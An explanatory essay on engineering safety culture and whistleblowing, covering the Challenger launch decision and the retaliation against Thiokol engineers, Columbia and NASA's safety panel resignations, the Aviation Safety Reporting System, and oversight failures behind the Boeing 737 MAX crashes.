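They had stronger evidence than they realised. The people on the call had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. When the Commission included the flights without damage, it found that heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest.

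Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, argued in 1997 that a good graph could have stopped the Challenger launch. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers hadn't had all the temperature data such a graph needed. The engineers had reached the right conclusion without one.

The officials with the final say didn't hear about the argument before the launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to tell Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships and didn't mention the O-rings. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and the launch director later told the Commission that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the argument.

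### What happened to the engineers who testified

Thiokol's lawyers advised the engineers to give the Rogers Commission yes-or-no answers and volunteer nothing, as Boisjoly recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*. Boisjoly, Thompson and Allan McDonald ignored the advice. McDonald had been Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site and had refused to sign the company's approval. He alerted the Commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center, and Boisjoly gave it his memos, including one from July 1985 in which he had warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order".

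By May 1986 McDonald had lost his staff and Boisjoly had lost his contact with NASA. Rogers asked McDonald whether the company had in effect punished him for being right, and McDonald said he felt it had. Ed Garrison, who ran Thiokol's aerospace group, replied that the company had changed many people's duties but demoted nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*.

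Garrison's reply had some basis. Thiokol had reorganised after the accident, and managers who supported the launch had also changed jobs. But Boisjoly says the head of the aerospace group had ordered him isolated from NASA while managers told him how important he was to the redesign. Garrison also criticised Boisjoly, the night before the May hearing, for making the company's internal problems public. Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, then told the Wall Street Journal that things would be different once the inquiry was over, because the company didn't pay people to "wander around the country gossiping". The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reports that more than 30 senators protested at the transfers and that NASA's inspector general opened an investigation.

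Members of the House of Representatives went further and proposed a temporary ban on NASA contracts for Thiokol, as the Congressional Record Index's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986) records. Thiokol soon announced that it had restored both men to their positions. According to NPR's 2021 obituary of McDonald, he became a vice-president and led the redesign of the joints. Boisjoly wrote that McDonald had only got his old job back and that others were directing the redesign. McDonald may have gained authority later, but both accounts suggest that Thiokol acted because Congress threatened its business with its main customer.

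Boisjoly stopped working in July 1986 because he found the company so hostile, and went on to disability pay. He filed two suits against Thiokol for a total of $3 billion, but a federal judge dismissed both in 1988 and barred him from refiling them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Some colleagues turned on the engineers because they thought the testimony was hurting the company. Bob Ebeling, who had called the first meeting about the cold, named the group the "Five Lepers". Shortly before he died in 2016, he still blamed himself for failing to stop the launch, according to Axios' *Unheard whistles* (2026).

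### Vaughan's explanation and its critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records to learn why experienced people had kept flying the shuttle with a joint that didn't work as designed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she attributed this to the "normalization of deviance", a process in which people accept one small departure from the standard, nothing goes wrong, and the departure becomes part of the standard.

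The designers had expected the O-rings not to erode at all. When hot gas wore some rubber away, engineers calculated that it could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. NASA therefore classed the erosion as acceptable. Later tests raised the safe limit to 0.125 inches. In April 1985 a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal. Mulloy then placed a formal constraint on future launches but waived it for six flights in a row. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe flight had made the next one seem less risky.

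Vaughan thought the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the joint was safe. She rejected the popular idea that they had knowingly risked astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. On the evening before the launch, the managers expected numbers, as NASA's engineering culture had taught them to, but Boisjoly could only offer his judgement.

Not everyone came to see the erosion as normal, however. Ebeling began a report in October 1985 with "HELP!" and told colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. A theory of how a whole organisation gets used to a danger needs to explain why the people closest to the joint didn't. Part of the explanation is that they had little power. Vaughan's account is consistent with this but doesn't emphasise it.

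It's also doubtful that Marshall's managers followed the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme's managers, but the Commission found that those managers had never heard of the O-ring constraint. Mulloy maintained that the O-rings were an issue for his own level to handle. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice "to accommodate a major customer", which is a commercial motive rather than a habit of thought.

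Hindsight is also a problem for the theory. Complicated machines often operate with known faults, and most of these faults never cause a disaster, so it's hard to tell beforehand which ones are dangerous. Vaughan's account is most convincing on the years before the launch, when each decision looked reasonable compared with the last. Thiokol's reversal within half an hour seems to have had more to do with pressure from NASA, its customer.

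### Columbia and the safety panel that resigned

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during its launch in January 2003 and hit the left wing. Foam had damaged shuttles before without causing a disaster, so managers saw the strike mainly as damage to repair after landing. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers cancelled the request. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth.

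In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. It found that engineers had again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that safety staff lacked money, independence and authority, and often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis.

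NASA also had outside advisers on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created in 1967 after three astronauts died in a fire during a test of the first Apollo spacecraft. The panel could publish criticism but couldn't make NASA act on it. In a report finished before the Columbia accident, for example, it repeated its call for a system that would let crews escape from the shuttle. The programme had not committed to building one, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *NASA Needs to Heed ASAP's Call for a Shuttle Crew Escape System* (2003).

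All nine members of the panel and two consultants resigned that September, after criticism from the board and Congress. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that the resignations would leave NASA and Congress free to reshape the panel's "charter and mission", according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). Some members also complained that NASA hadn't taken their concerns seriously, according to the news summary *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003).

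Two weeks later a dozen former members made the more serious accusation that NASA had dismissed panel members who argued with it about the shuttle's safety, or had forced them to resign, according to *Former ASAP members criticize shuttle funding* (2003). If that's true, the remaining members had good reason to be careful about criticising NASA. NASA also kept some financial control over the panel, because under a new charter its safety office paid the panel's running costs of about $555,000 a year. In 2005 Congress required the panel to report every year to lawmakers as well as to NASA's administrator, which made it harder for NASA to keep the panel's criticism private.

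The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's engineering requirements and decide every request for an exception. Warwick, in Flight International, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte's reason: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also wanted NASA's head office to control and pay for safety staff directly. It predicted that people inside NASA would resist these changes.

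NASA set up such an authority in 2005 and gave senior engineers personal responsibility for particular technical subjects, but replaced it with a looser system the following year. Under the new system, senior engineers, safety specialists and medical staff, whom the programmes don't pay, must agree before a programme accepts a significant safety risk, and they can take a disagreement up to the administrator. NASA thus kept the separate funding and the right to appeal, but no longer had a single independent owner of all requirements and exceptions. The specialists now work close to the projects, which is an advantage but may also make it harder for them to oppose their colleagues.

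### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

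The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA knew about aviation from its research and had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for most of it. It works like this:

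1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of a cabin crew describes what happened. The person's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
2. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report within a few days. If it describes an accident or a crime, they pass it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without identifying the source.
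4. An analyst may telephone the person to ask for details.
5. NASA stamps the identity strip with the date and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no record of the name.
6. Analysts remove anything else that might identify the people involved and add selected reports to a public database.

The receipt is valuable because the FAA promises limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days. This applies only if the violation was unintentional, didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the person's first in five years. The FAA also can't use the report itself as evidence, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

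These rules give a pilot a selfish reason to be honest about a mistake, which probably works better than an appeal to duty. They don't excuse recklessness. They also don't bind airlines, so an employer that learns of the mistake another way can still discipline the pilot.

ASRS received a few hundred reports a month in its early years and about 100,000 a year by the late 2010s, and its total has passed two million. Many of its alerts concern problems that are cheap to fix, such as an error on a chart or a taxiway sign that pilots can't see. NASA's analysts noticed that crews often confused 10,000 feet with 11,000 feet when controllers read them out as "one zero thousand" and "one one thousand". The FAA's rules now let controllers add "ten thousand" or "eleven thousand" to make the height clear.

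Britain started a similar scheme in 1982, and NASA later began collecting confidential reports from American railway workers.

### What voluntary reports can't measure

NASA warns users of the ASRS database not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens. If reports of planes flying at the wrong altitude doubled in a year, pilots may have made twice as many mistakes, or the FAA may have installed better radar that detected more of them, giving more pilots a reason to seek immunity. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes went unreported, so ASRS can show that a hazard exists but can't give an accident rate.

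To get reliable incident rates, NASA paid for a telephone survey of about 24,000 randomly chosen airline pilots between 2001 and 2004. When the Associated Press asked for the results, NASA refused in 2007, saying they might damage public confidence in airlines and the companies' profits. According to the AP's source, the survey had found at least twice as many bird strikes and near collisions as other government monitoring. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned that explanation after a public outcry, and the agency released an edited version of the data that December. Griffin doubted the survey's methods, which justified publishing the results with a warning but not withholding them. Although NASA had protected individual pilots well for 30 years, it was reluctant to publish findings that might embarrass the airline industry.

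### The Boeing 737 MAX

ASRS didn't prevent the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so before the first crash few pilots could have reported a concern about it.

In November 2018, after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, one captain complained to ASRS that the manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". By then the FAA already knew about the software and had issued instructions for dealing with it. Journalists found the captain's report in the database after the second crash. The people who could have warned of the problem earlier worked at Boeing, but ASRS was mainly for people who fly, guide and maintain aircraft.

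The FAA authorises some employees of manufacturers to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. Boeing chose and paid the employees who did this work at the company. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. Delegation is practical because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft best and the FAA couldn't easily hire enough people to replace them. But an engineer who finds a problem for the FAA may delay a project that her managers want to finish.

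The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 gives several examples of information that did not get outside Boeing. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS misbehave, but the company kept the single-sensor design.

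Boeing had also surveyed its authorised employees in 2016. Of those who replied, 39% reported signs of undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. He wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. The programme kept the line running, and Pierson retired that summer. Investigators didn't establish that factory mistakes caused either 737 MAX crash, so his warning doesn't show that stopping the line would have prevented them.

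In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees act on its behalf and forbade manufacturers to interfere with those employees' work. It also extended the whistleblower protections for airline staff to manufacturers' staff. Most AI employees still lack such protection under federal law. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had made its authorised employees more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and who is laid off first.
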